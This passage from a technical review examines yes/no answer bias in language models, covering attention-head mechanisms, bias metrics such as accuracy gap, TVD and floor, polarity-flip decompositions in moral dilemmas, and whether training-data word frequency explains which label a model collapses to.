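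The total score fell in every test they report, but the answers changed in different ways. The table gives results for two tests in which half the correct answers are "yes": MuSiQue, which needs several facts per question, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics. The share of "yes" answers follows from the precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report. (Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds.)

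| Test and model | "Yes" answers before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3 | 32% → 42% | 72.0% → 75.7% |
| MuSiQue, Mistral | 25% → 37% | 64.9% → 70.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 29% → 79% | 53.7% → 54.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 16% → 77% | 50.1% → 51.2% |
| GSM8K, Gemma | 77% → 82% | 53.3% → 52.4% |

On MuSiQue, the training corrected some wrong "no" answers, and accuracy rose for both Llama and Mistral. On GSM8K, both models switched from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes", while accuracy stayed close to chance. Yu and colleagues count this as an improvement because Mistral's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.247 to 0.617. But a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.667 on the same test. The GSM8K result therefore suggests that the training shifted the models' bias from "no" to "yes" rather than removing it.

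A positive score also doesn't mean that a model favors "no", because other parts of the network can outweigh what the heads contribute. Before the training, Gemma had a score of 160 on GSM8K but already answered "yes" 77% of the time. After the training, Llama's score was still positive, at 75, although it now answered "yes" to 79% of the questions.

Training these heads changed the model's answers, which is causal evidence that the heads affect them. It does not show that attention to "No" was the cause, because the training rewarded the answer "yes" directly and could have produced it in other ways. When Yu and colleagues trained randomly chosen heads as a control, F1 scores were generally worse, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. In another variant, which left part of each head's attention weights unchanged, F1 sometimes improved even though the negative attention score was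 higher. A cleaner test would change the attention to "Yes" and "No" while the model answers, without training it towards either label.

When the models answered in their own words instead of with "yes" or "no", the intervention changed accuracy on the three tests by less than one percentage point. For Llama, the shift towards positive answers also appeared in prompts that asked for "True" or "False", which an explanation based only on the word "No" does not easily account for. The heads may respond to negative answers more generally, or to whichever option comes last.

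In a follow-up, three of the same researchers, Song, Yu and Yoon, found behavioural evidence for part of the explanation. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer open models and GPT-4o on the same underlying questions in two formats. The models preferred the negative answer less strongly when they chose between two written-out options than when they had to say "yes" or "no". This fits a mechanism that depends on the answer words. However, the study compared answers, not attention heads, so the result would also fit a preference for producing "No" that arises in the last layer.

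### How the mechanisms could work together

A single model could contain all three mechanisms, because each layer adds to the same vector. If we ignore the final normalisation, their contributions to the log-odds also add up. Suppose attention to "No" contributes 0.6 towards "no", frequency neurons contribute 0.2 towards "yes", and a clause in the lease contributes 2 towards "yes". With the lease, the model answers "yes" by 1.6. Without it, the model answers "no" by 0.4. The answer changes because the clause is absent from the input, so no signal has to fade. Fading matters when the input contains something that the network represents weakly, such as an unusual picture.

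These mechanisms can favor different labels. The constants depend on the labels in the training set, frequency neurons depend on the words in the pretraining text, and attention depends on the wording of the instruction. A fallback answer that matches the majority label in one dataset is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

These mechanisms are compatible with the explanations from training. Fine-tuning on mostly negative answers could create the bias by producing heads that attend to "No", through which the bias reaches the output. Changing the label balance alone could not separate the cause in training from the mechanism in the network, but changing the attention weights or ablating neurons in the finished model could.

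In a newer study, Guo and Yuan converted the intermediate vectors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into label scores and found that the preference between the two labels stayed near zero until the last few layers. Frequency neurons act in those layers, but heads in earlier layers could still be responsible for the preference, because the conversion uses the final matrix and may miss a preference that is not yet in the form of an output word.

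## How yes/no bias is measured

Accuracy is a poor way to detect label collapse. On a yes/no test where each answer is correct half the time, a model that always answers "no" scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average. Researchers therefore measure a model's preference between the labels separately from its accuracy.

### Measures that need the correct answers

One way is to calculate accuracy twice, once on the items whose correct answer is "yes" and once on the items whose correct answer is "no". The accuracy gap is the difference:

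gap = Acc(yes) − Acc(no)

A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0 on "yes" items and 1 on "no" items, so its gap is 0 − 1 = −1. No gap can be larger in size, and the minus sign means that the bias is towards "no".

Total variation distance compares the mix of answers a model gives with the mix of correct answers. Bhatt and Ivanova use it in this form:

TVD = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|, summed over the labels

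where G(x) is the share of items with correct label x and M(x) is the share of the model's answers that are x. For the model that always answers "no" on a balanced test, this is ½(|0.5 − 0| + |0.5 − 1|) = 0.5. TVD has no sign, so it gives the size of a bias but not its direction. Its maximum also depends on the number of labels. On a balanced test with four options, a constant answer scores 0.75, so it is misleading to compare TVD values from yes/no and multiple-choice tests.

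The third measure is the smaller of Acc(yes) and Acc(no), sometimes called the floor. Here is how four simple respondents score on a balanced test:

| Respondent | Acc(yes) | Acc(no) | Accuracy | Gap | TVD | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Some evidence, leans to "no" | 50% | 90% | 70% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
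| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a balanced yes/no test where every response is "yes" or "no", TVD is half the gap between the accuracies on the two labels, and the floor, the lower of the two, is overall accuracy minus TVD. Readers can therefore calculate both accuracies from results that give only overall accuracy and TVD. Bhatt and Ivanova report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% with a TVD of 0.41 on yes/no questions from bAbI, a set of short reading-comprehension exercises. The model therefore gave the same label to 91% of the questions. It was right on all the items where that label was correct and on only 18% of the others, rather than slightly better than chance on both.

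All of these measures count answers, so they cannot show how strong a preference is or whether the model has some evidence that its preference outweighs. Log-odds can. Suppose a model's log-odds of "yes" against "no" average −1 on "yes" items and −3 on "no" items. Greedy decoding might return "no" every time, but the log-odds are 2 higher when "yes" is correct. Call this difference the separation:

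separation = mean log-odds on "yes" items − mean log-odds on "no" items

The midpoint of the two means, here −2, measures the preference for "no". If a model finds no evidence in its inputs, its separation is about zero. If it finds evidence but has a stronger preference, its separation is positive, even though the answers look identical. The Llama model on bAbI must have been in the second position, because its accuracy rose to about 88% when Bhatt and Ivanova subtracted each label's average score. (Another measure, the negative bias score, belongs with questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.)

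### A benchmark that reports the worse half

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses the floor as its main score. Its 14,320 prompts test simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", or "no" if the question is whether this is false. Other prompts contain invalid inferences, such as concluding from "might" that something is probable, and for these the answers are reversed. For both valid and invalid inferences, the correct answer is therefore "yes" to some prompts and "no" to others.

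Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. The table shows some of the results. Overall accuracy is closer to the accuracy on valid inferences than to the accuracy on invalid ones, because the benchmark has more valid inferences.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | +0.10 | 0.642 |
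| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | −0.25 | 0.570 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | +0.03 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | −0.34 | 0.455 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7% | −0.60 | 0.287 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.9% | −0.57 | 0.274 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 54.8% | +0.84 | 0.095 |

Llama 3.1 8B has almost no bias, but its accuracy is no better than chance, so a gap near zero doesn't show that a model can do the task. Qwen 3 0.6B is more accurate, but mostly because it tends to answer "yes".

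People tend to say "yes" whatever the truth. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, give two possible reasons: social pressure to agree with the person asking, and imitation of the data people learn from. In this benchmark, fifteen models lean towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", and seven of the nine that did better than a coin flip lean towards "no". All three DeepSeek-R1 models lean towards "yes" and all four Gemma 4 models towards "no", but Qwen 3 models lean in different directions depending on their size. The direction also depends on the task. The twelve models in Bhatt and Ivanova's later study, including some from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, generally leaned towards "no" on yes/no questions that followed two worked examples.

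A model's own bias matters most on inferences that models find hard. On the easiest pattern, from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models lean towards "yes". On the two hardest, the models split 13 to 16 and 12 to 17. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the content of these hard inferences doesn't lead models towards the same answer, so each model's answer comes mostly from its own bias.

For the strongest models, however, a low floor reflects negation more than yes/no bias. Accuracy across all models fell to 29.2% on questions that began "Does it not follow that". In ordinary English, someone who answers "yes" to such a question may mean that the conclusion does follow. Gemma 4 31B got every question right when the wording was "valid" or "invalid to conclude", but only half right in the "follow" form. On questions without negation, it was right about 98% of the time whether the correct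 answer was "yes" or "no", and Opus 4.7 had a floor of 0.87, compared with 0.57 overall.

The weaker models still do poorly when the negated questions are removed. Only 10 of the 29 then do better than a coin flip, and Qwen 3 0.6B has a floor of 0.03. Hasan and colleagues also report that models with larger gaps have lower floors, with a correlation of −0.82. Part of this correlation is mathematically built in, because the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the size of the gap.

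Refusals can also make a bias look smaller. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no usable answer to 61.5% of the prompts and answered "yes" to nearly all the rest. Its gap is only +0.39 because each refusal counts as a mistake and lowers Acc(yes). Most models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so their results describe immediate answers.

### Asking the question both ways

These measures need a correct answer for every question. Moral questions may not have one, and nobody can grade an answer about a lease if the input doesn't include the lease. A polarity flip doesn't need a correct answer. The model gets the question in two opposite wordings, so that "yes" to one means the same as "no" to the other.

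Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found yes/no bias this way in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Huang's summary in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the models too often answered "yes" to both versions of a question or "no" to both. The effect was far larger than people's sensitivity to wording and stayed stable across repeated answers.

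Suppose the two questions are "Do you approve of this action?" and "Do you oppose this action?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when support means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when support means answering "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is its bias, from −1 (always answers "no") to +1 (always answers "yes").

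| Respondent | "Approve?" | "Oppose?" | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Always "no" | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Consistently for the action | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Consistently against the action | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin flips | Either | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent that always answers "yes" supports the action in the first question and rejects it in the second, so its stance cancels out and only the bias is left. For the consistent respondents, the bias cancels out. A model can also have both a stance and a bias. If it answers "yes" to "approve?" 80% of the time and "no" to "oppose?" 40% of the time, its stance z is 0.2 and its bias b is 0.4.

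Both probabilities must refer to support for the action. If p₋ were the probability of answering "yes" to "oppose?", a model that consistently supported the action would have b = 1, and its opinion would be counted as bias.

### Word, position or verdict

If a model answers "no" to both a question and its polarity-flipped version, it may favor the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang's study was designed to separate these causes, which a simple polarity flip cannot do.

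It uses 20 moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone, failing to act, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option does more good on balance and the other follows a moral rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model may reason before answering. This produced 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Having so many trials makes each estimate more stable, but the evidence comes from only 18 dilemmas.

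To measure stance without yes/no questions, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was. The stance θ is the rating of the cost–benefit course minus the rating of the alternative, scaled from −1 to +1. Across 24 combinations of wording and scale, θ varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on average, depending on the configuration, while the same models' yes/no bias was as large as 0.91.

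The next step was to vary the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". Preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, while preference for a position reverses:

b with "yes" first = word + position
b with "no" first = word − position

The word component is therefore the average of the two biases, and the position component is half their difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. With "no" first, its bias would be −0.48. Most of the preference for "no" remains after balancing the order. The attention study by Yu and colleagues lacked this check.

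In yes/no questions, the word "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. To separate a preference for the word from a preference for the verdict, Huang had models answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied what the letters meant, their order and whether the wording used "approve" or "oppose". Averaging over the letters and positions leaves the preference for the affirmative or negative verdict. Huang repeated the test with other labels, such as "1" and "2".

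| Configuration | Bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

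Sonnet 4.5 has the largest yes/no bias in the study, but when it answers with letters it has no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary polarity-flip test, with a bias of −0.08, even though it has the largest verdict preference, +0.42.

Luna's +0.42 may be partly a product of the test. A bias toward affirming should also make a model answer "yes" to both "approve?" and "oppose?", which would give a positive word component, but Luna's was −0.03. A bias against the word "yes" could cancel the bias toward affirming, but Luna showed no bias against "yes" when the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, or "I do" and "I do not". Luna may instead answer differently when it has to translate its verdict into another label.

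A second version of the experiment also suggests that the result depends on the test. Huang rewrote the whole question, rather than changing one verb, so that "yes" supported one course of action in the first wording and the other in the second. Luna's verdict preference fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, while its word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. A single number for Luna's yes/no bias would therefore be misleading without the exact wording of the question.

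The rewritten questions gave Sonnet 4.5 a bias of −0.96, close to the original −0.91. Its figures are less reliable because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no questions had a readable answer to every version. A neutral respondent could also honestly say "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", but should then reject both when answering with letters too, which Sonnet 4.5 did not do. Only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough readable answers for that comparison.

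Every configuration had at least one component with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. With so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance. Under a stricter test that also ignored very small effects, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one component that passed.

### Reasoning and free-text answers

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases. With a budget of up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's bias went from −0.91 to −0.22. In other models, the components of the bias did not always change together. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias went from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word bias stayed at about −0.15. As Luna's reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, its verdict preference fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, but its overall bias hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19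 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

Enabling reasoning does not guarantee that a model will reason. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, the median call used only seven. Comparisons between settings therefore need to account for how many reasoning tokens the model used.

Huang also removed the labels. The models read a dilemma and stated in their own words what they would do, and a judge model recorded which course they chose or that they made no clear commitment. Two judge models from different families recorded a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer made a clear commitment.

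The stance in these answers correlated with the acceptability ratings at a median of 0.87 across configurations, and equally well with z from the yes/no questions. So polarity flips can recover a model's opinion even when its individual answers are biased. The agreement between judges shows only that the answers were easy to classify. Free text could have biases of its own. The prompts also still demanded a decision (one began "You must decide"), so the high commitment rate does not show how often a model would admit that it lacked the information to answer.

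### Why the bias appears when nothing decides the question

A model with strong views on every dilemma could have a large label preference that never affects its answers. To separate the two, Huang fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here m is the strength of the label preference, in the same units as stance, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The fraction inside σ is the log-odds of supporting the action. Like Bayes' rule in log-odds form, it adds two terms. The stance contributes θ/s, and the preference for "yes" contributes m/s, with a sign that changes when the question flips.

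Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the stance is 0, the log-odds are +1 in one question and −1 in the other. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so b is about 0.46. If the stance is 0.4, b falls to 0.22. If it is 0.8, the log-odds are +5 and +3, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.953, and b is about 0.04. The model's preference for "yes" is the same in all three cases, but it changes the probabilities less when the stance is strong.

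Greedy decoding makes the transition abrupt. With m = 0.2, a model answers "yes" to both questions whenever its stance is between −0.2 and +0.2, and is consistent outside that range, so a test made up mostly of easy questions could miss the bias entirely.

As expected, models tend to answer the paired questions consistently on dilemmas where their ratings clearly favor one course, and inconsistently where the ratings are nearly tied. In the fit, similar near-zero biases also have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little preference for "yes" or "no", which is fairly good evidence that its preference is small. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, so its small overall bias is much weaker evidence of a small preference.

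Huang tested the formula's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before examining the model's yes/no answers. The predicted word component was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position component was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position component better. The formula helps explain when bias appears, but its parameters do not yet reliably predict answers to particular questions.

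### What a test without evidence would need

Moral dilemmas differ from no-evidence inputs because each describes a situation in detail, so a stance near zero may reflect strong reasons on both sides. When a question is about a lease that the input doesn't include, there is no reason to favor either answer. The logistic model suggests that label preference would dominate in both cases, but Huang did not test inputs without evidence.

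A direct test could ask pairs of questions about a lease that is missing from the input, such as "Is the monthly rent above $1,000?" and "Is the monthly rent $1,000 or less?" For any lease with a fixed rent, the correct answer is "yes" to exactly one of these. Neither question contains the word "not", which caused serious problems in the probability benchmark. "Does the lease allow pets?" and "Does the lease forbid pets?" would be a worse pair, because a lease may not mention pets, and then "no" may be correct for both.

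The flip would also separate two kinds of fallback that look the same when the only test is an empty input. A model might assume that most rents are above $1,000 and answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Then z = 1 and b = 0, and the fallback comes from an expectation about rents. If the model answers "no" to both, then z = 0 and b = −1, and the fallback is a preference for a label or for rejecting what the question proposes. The same ambiguity affects the X-ray models that answered "no" to every question about a cat.

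The test would need to vary the order of the options and use neutral labels, for the same reasons as in Huang's study. It would also need to include the same questions with the lease attached, to check that the model can then answer them. A separate version with an abstention option would show whether the model can recognise that the lease is missing.

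## Which answer wins, and whether training frequency explains it

A polarity flip can reveal a model's bias towards "no", but not its cause. The usual explanation is that the model falls back on the most common label in its training data. *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), for example, suggests that some models lean towards "yes" because their training data may contain more "yes" than "no" answers. This is a guess until someone counts the answers, and what the explanation predicts depends on what they count.

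One way to measure training frequency is to count words in the pretraining text. In English, "no" is almost certainly more common than "yes", because it also occurs in phrases such as "no evidence" and "no longer". If word frequency determined the fallback answer, it would therefore be "no" on every topic. Counting only replies to yes/no questions might give the opposite result, since people tend to say "yes".

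Another possible explanation is the frequency of each answer in the fine-tuning data. The model should then favor the most common answer there or, if the blind-guess hypothesis is right, the most common answer among the unfamiliar examples. That could be either label. Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) report in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* that 62% of the answers in BoolQ, a widely used set of yes/no questions, are "yes", so fine-tuning on BoolQ alone would favor "yes". Most companies do not publish the full mix of data behind their chat models, but the explanation is easy to test on a base model, which has had no fine-tuning and so should not have the bias.

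Finally, "majority" can refer to the worked examples in the prompt. If six of eight examples have the answer "no", a model may answer "no" too often, which researchers call majority-label bias. These examples don't change the model's weights, so they are training data only in a loose sense. When the prompt has no examples, or the same number for each label, majority-label bias should produce no preference.

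### Word counts in the pretraining text

The best-known evidence that models favor common words comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to sort texts into 14 topics that were equally common in the test set. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, the correlation between a name's frequency and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

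A correlation of 0.67 means that word frequency accounts for only about 45% of the variation between topics. The result comes from 14 words and one dataset, and the frequencies come from Google Ngrams, not GPT-3's training text. Still, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that learned constants in the output stage of BERT and GPT-2 are related to word frequency, so these older models do have a place to store this information.

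In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) call word frequency only "one possible cause" of a preference for certain labels, and they found a preference that frequency cannot explain. They asked GPT-J, an open model from 2021, whether a text was "hate" or "neutral", but gave it random words instead of a text. With random English words, GPT-J had no preference. With random words from a collection of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although the two labels were nearly equally common in that collection. The labels' frequency in GPT-J's pretraining text was the same in both tests. The input vocabulary differed, and GPT-J associated the vocabulary of the tweets with "hate" even in random order.

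The same could happen with a question about a missing lease. Words such as "landlord" and "sublet" may have appeared more often near one answer than the other in the pretraining data, even though they don't answer the question. The model's fallback answer could then differ between legal and medical questions.

Models trained on the same text also prefer different answers. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) compared Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found no consistent favorite among the answer letters. If letter frequency in the training data determined the favorite, models of all sizes should have had the same one.

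### Whether models copy the human "yes"

Bhatt and Ivanova used language models to test their two explanations for the human tendency to say "yes". A model that only learns to predict text is under no social pressure, but it might learn the same tendency if "yes" is the more common answer in its training text.

They tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, half of them base models and half fine-tuned to follow instructions. One test had 2,100 general-knowledge questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other had 2,056 questions that each came with a sentence of context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan, given that Chao is making Yan's job easier. Half the correct answers in each test were "yes".

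When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge test. On the test with context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no". After Bhatt and Ivanova added an instruction and two worked examples, one for each answer, MPT switched from "yes" to "no" on the general-knowledge test, and Falcon made the same switch on the test with context.

Models in the same family favored the same answer when given the same test and prompt, which is consistent with a cause in their shared training data. But the number of times "yes" and "no" occur in a model's pretraining text cannot explain why three families favored different answers on different tests, because that text is the same for every test.

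Bhatt and Ivanova also measured each model's preference between "yes" and "no" with no context at all, then subtracted it from the model's scores. This should remove the bias if the model has one fixed preference between the words. In three of the four combinations of test and prompt, the average bias changed direction, and in one of these it became slightly larger. In the fourth, 44% of the bias remained.

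In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the instruction-tuned models were less biased than the base models on average, so fine-tuning reduced a bias that was already there. An OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and its instruction-tuned version still did so for 1,156.

The strength of OLMo's preference for "no" is also hard to explain by word counts. The base model's average probability of "yes" rounded to 0.0%, meaning it was below one in 2,000. "No" is more common than "yes" in English text, but not 2,000 times more common. In the same test, two Llama base models answered "yes" to 65% and 70% of the questions, although they also learned from large amounts of English text.

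Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human tendency to say "yes" is mainly social, because the models do not share it. That conclusion needs more evidence, since they did not count how often questions in the models' training text are answered "yes" or "no", and the balance may be different in the conversation children learn from. The study's results are stronger evidence about models, and they count against any explanation that predicts the same answer on every test.

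### A reported lean towards "no" in English

Braun (2025) reports in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that models lean towards "no" in English, even when "no" means agreement. Survey researchers use "acquiescence" to mean the human tendency to agree. Braun gave five models 7,595 questions, mostly about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral version with two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other versions included "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

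In English, the models chose "Void" or its equivalent 31% to 203% more often when Braun replaced the named options with a plain yes/no question. When the question was "Do you disagree?", every model except Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" more often than it chose "Void" in the neutral version. He concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

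The comparison for "Do you disagree?" is doubtful. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, so the natural comparison is with "Valid", not "Void". The table below uses Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions. Each percentage is the share of answers that amount to choosing the first option ("Valid" in the example). The last column is the bias b from the polarity flip, which is positive when answers lean towards "yes".

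| Model | Named options | "Agree?" answered "yes" | "Disagree?" answered "no" | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models chose the first option less often when that meant answering "no", and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A preference for the word "no" would have had the reverse effect, so Braun's counts suggest that most of these models lean towards "yes", as people do. He cites an estimate of about 10% for the human effect.

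The increase in "Void" answers could come from the neutral version. In the two largest English tasks, the first option was correct about half the time, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it for 86% of all the English questions when the options had names. That option was also printed first, so its position may have favored it. A yes/no question could then raise the number of "Void" answers just by reducing that preference.

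The lean towards "yes" could also come from misreading the question. Models often make mistakes with negation, and a model that overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" gives the same answer to both questions. The English data are therefore weak evidence for a preference for either word.

Hasan and colleagues found leanings toward both "yes" and "no" among newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers the word "no" and comes closest to the word-count prediction in Huang's data, but Claude Sonnet 5 does not share that preference.

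### One answer from balanced examples

Guo and Yuan offer the most direct test of word counts. They gave the same models prompts with worked examples and compared the results across 20 pairs of label words. Ten of the pairs used the same film-review sentences and differed only in the labels for favorable and unfavorable reviews, such as "strong" and "weak" or "kind" and "cruel".

These prompts contain evidence, so a model that gives every sentence the same label has failed to use it, whereas a model asked about a missing lease has none to use. The same preference may still produce the answer in both cases.

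Two of the five models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, generate text one token at a time, from left to right. The other three are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps. LLaDA-8B-Base and LLaDA-8B-Instruct share their pretraining, while iLLaDA-8B-Base was pretrained separately on a different, larger collection of text.

The table shows how often each model gave the first label of a pair for 200 sentences, after eight examples in alternating order. The first label was correct for half of the sentences.

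| Labels | LLaDA base | LLaDA instruct | iLLaDA | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| yes/no | 46% | 57% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| kind/cruel | 100% | 100% | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| true/false | 41% | 96% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
| safe/unsafe | 35% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| strong/weak | 49% | 47% | 48% | 59% | 48% |

Majority-label bias cannot explain why Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 always answered "yes", because the prompt had equally many examples of each label. The last example was a "no", so copying the most recent label would have produced "no". Word frequency would also favor "no", which is more common than "yes" in English. Fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation for Qwen3.5-9B-Base because it is a base model.

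The diffusion models stayed near balance on "yes" and "no", but LLaDA base collapsed on 14 of the 20 pairs, so diffusion does not by itself prevent collapse. The label words and the model's training appear to matter more than how the model generates text.

### The model's own preference against word frequency

To find out what determines the winning label, Guo and Yuan looked at the 45 combinations of model and label pair that typically collapsed with four or more examples. They removed the examples and measured the log-odds of the two labels given only the sentence. In 33 of the 45 cases (73%), the model preferred the label it had collapsed to. They then removed the sentence as well, leaving only "Answer:". They could measure the preference this way in 37 cases, and it matched the collapsed label in 28 of them (76%).

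Word frequency predicted the winning label no better than chance. In 14 cases, one label was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in a text corpus, and the more common label won in 7 of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%, so word frequency may still have a moderate influence. The cases also reuse the same models and words, so they provide weaker evidence than 14 independent cases would.

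Using 50% as the standard for the model's own preference has another problem. With eight alternating examples, Guo and Yuan report 52 collapses in which most answers were readable. The first label of the pair won in 48 of them, and that label was also the answer in the first example of every prompt. Always predicting the first label would therefore have been right 92% of the time, without measuring anything inside the model. The "yes" from Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 could partly reflect the fact that "yes" was the answer in the first example. A prompt that starts with a "no" example would test that.

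Three label pairs that Guo and Yuan added later help separate these explanations. Four of the five models collapsed to "old" with new/old, and four collapsed to "immoral" with moral/immoral. The first label lost in both pairs, so a rule that the first label always wins would have failed. The models' own preferences still matched the direction of collapse in 7 of 9 cases, both with the sentence and with the empty context. With the empty context, the models preferred the rarer word in 7 of the 9 cases. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence that the label prior reflects more than word frequency.

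Models with similar label priors can differ in whether they collapse. Choosing between "positive" and "negative" without examples, LLaDA base gave "positive" an average probability of 77% and iLLaDA gave it 70%. With examples, LLaDA base collapsed to "positive", whereas iLLaDA used them well enough to classify between 87% and 96% of the sentences correctly.

Examples can reverse the preference. iLLaDA leaned towards "safe", at 61%, when it was given no examples, but with four or more it answered "unsafe" to every sentence in all 51 conditions that Guo and Yuan tested.

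The label prior also becomes less informative with more labels. In a separate test with sets of four labels, models collapsed to the label they preferred without examples in 144 of 435 cases (33%, compared with 25% by chance).

### Where the preference appears, and what changes it

Guo and Yuan also read the label scores from the intermediate layers of three models. In iLLaDA, as in Llama 3, the preference stayed near zero until the last few layers. In LLaDA base, the scores for the two labels in several pairs, including circle/square and true/false, already differed greatly at layer 0, before any processing. The vector for the answer position represents only a blank there, so it cannot contain information about the sentence. For these pairs, part of the bias seems to be built into how the model represents the labels. But this evidence is only observational, because Guo and Yuan did not test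 whether changing the vectors changed the answers.

Fine-tuning can create a collapse or remove one. LLaDA base answered "true" to 41% of the sentences, and its instruction-tuned version answered "true" to 96%. When the labels were "easy" and "hard", the share of "easy" answers fell from 97% to 47%. Both versions had the same pretraining text, so its word counts cannot explain the difference. Label frequencies in the fine-tuning data might explain it, but Guo and Yuan did not count them.

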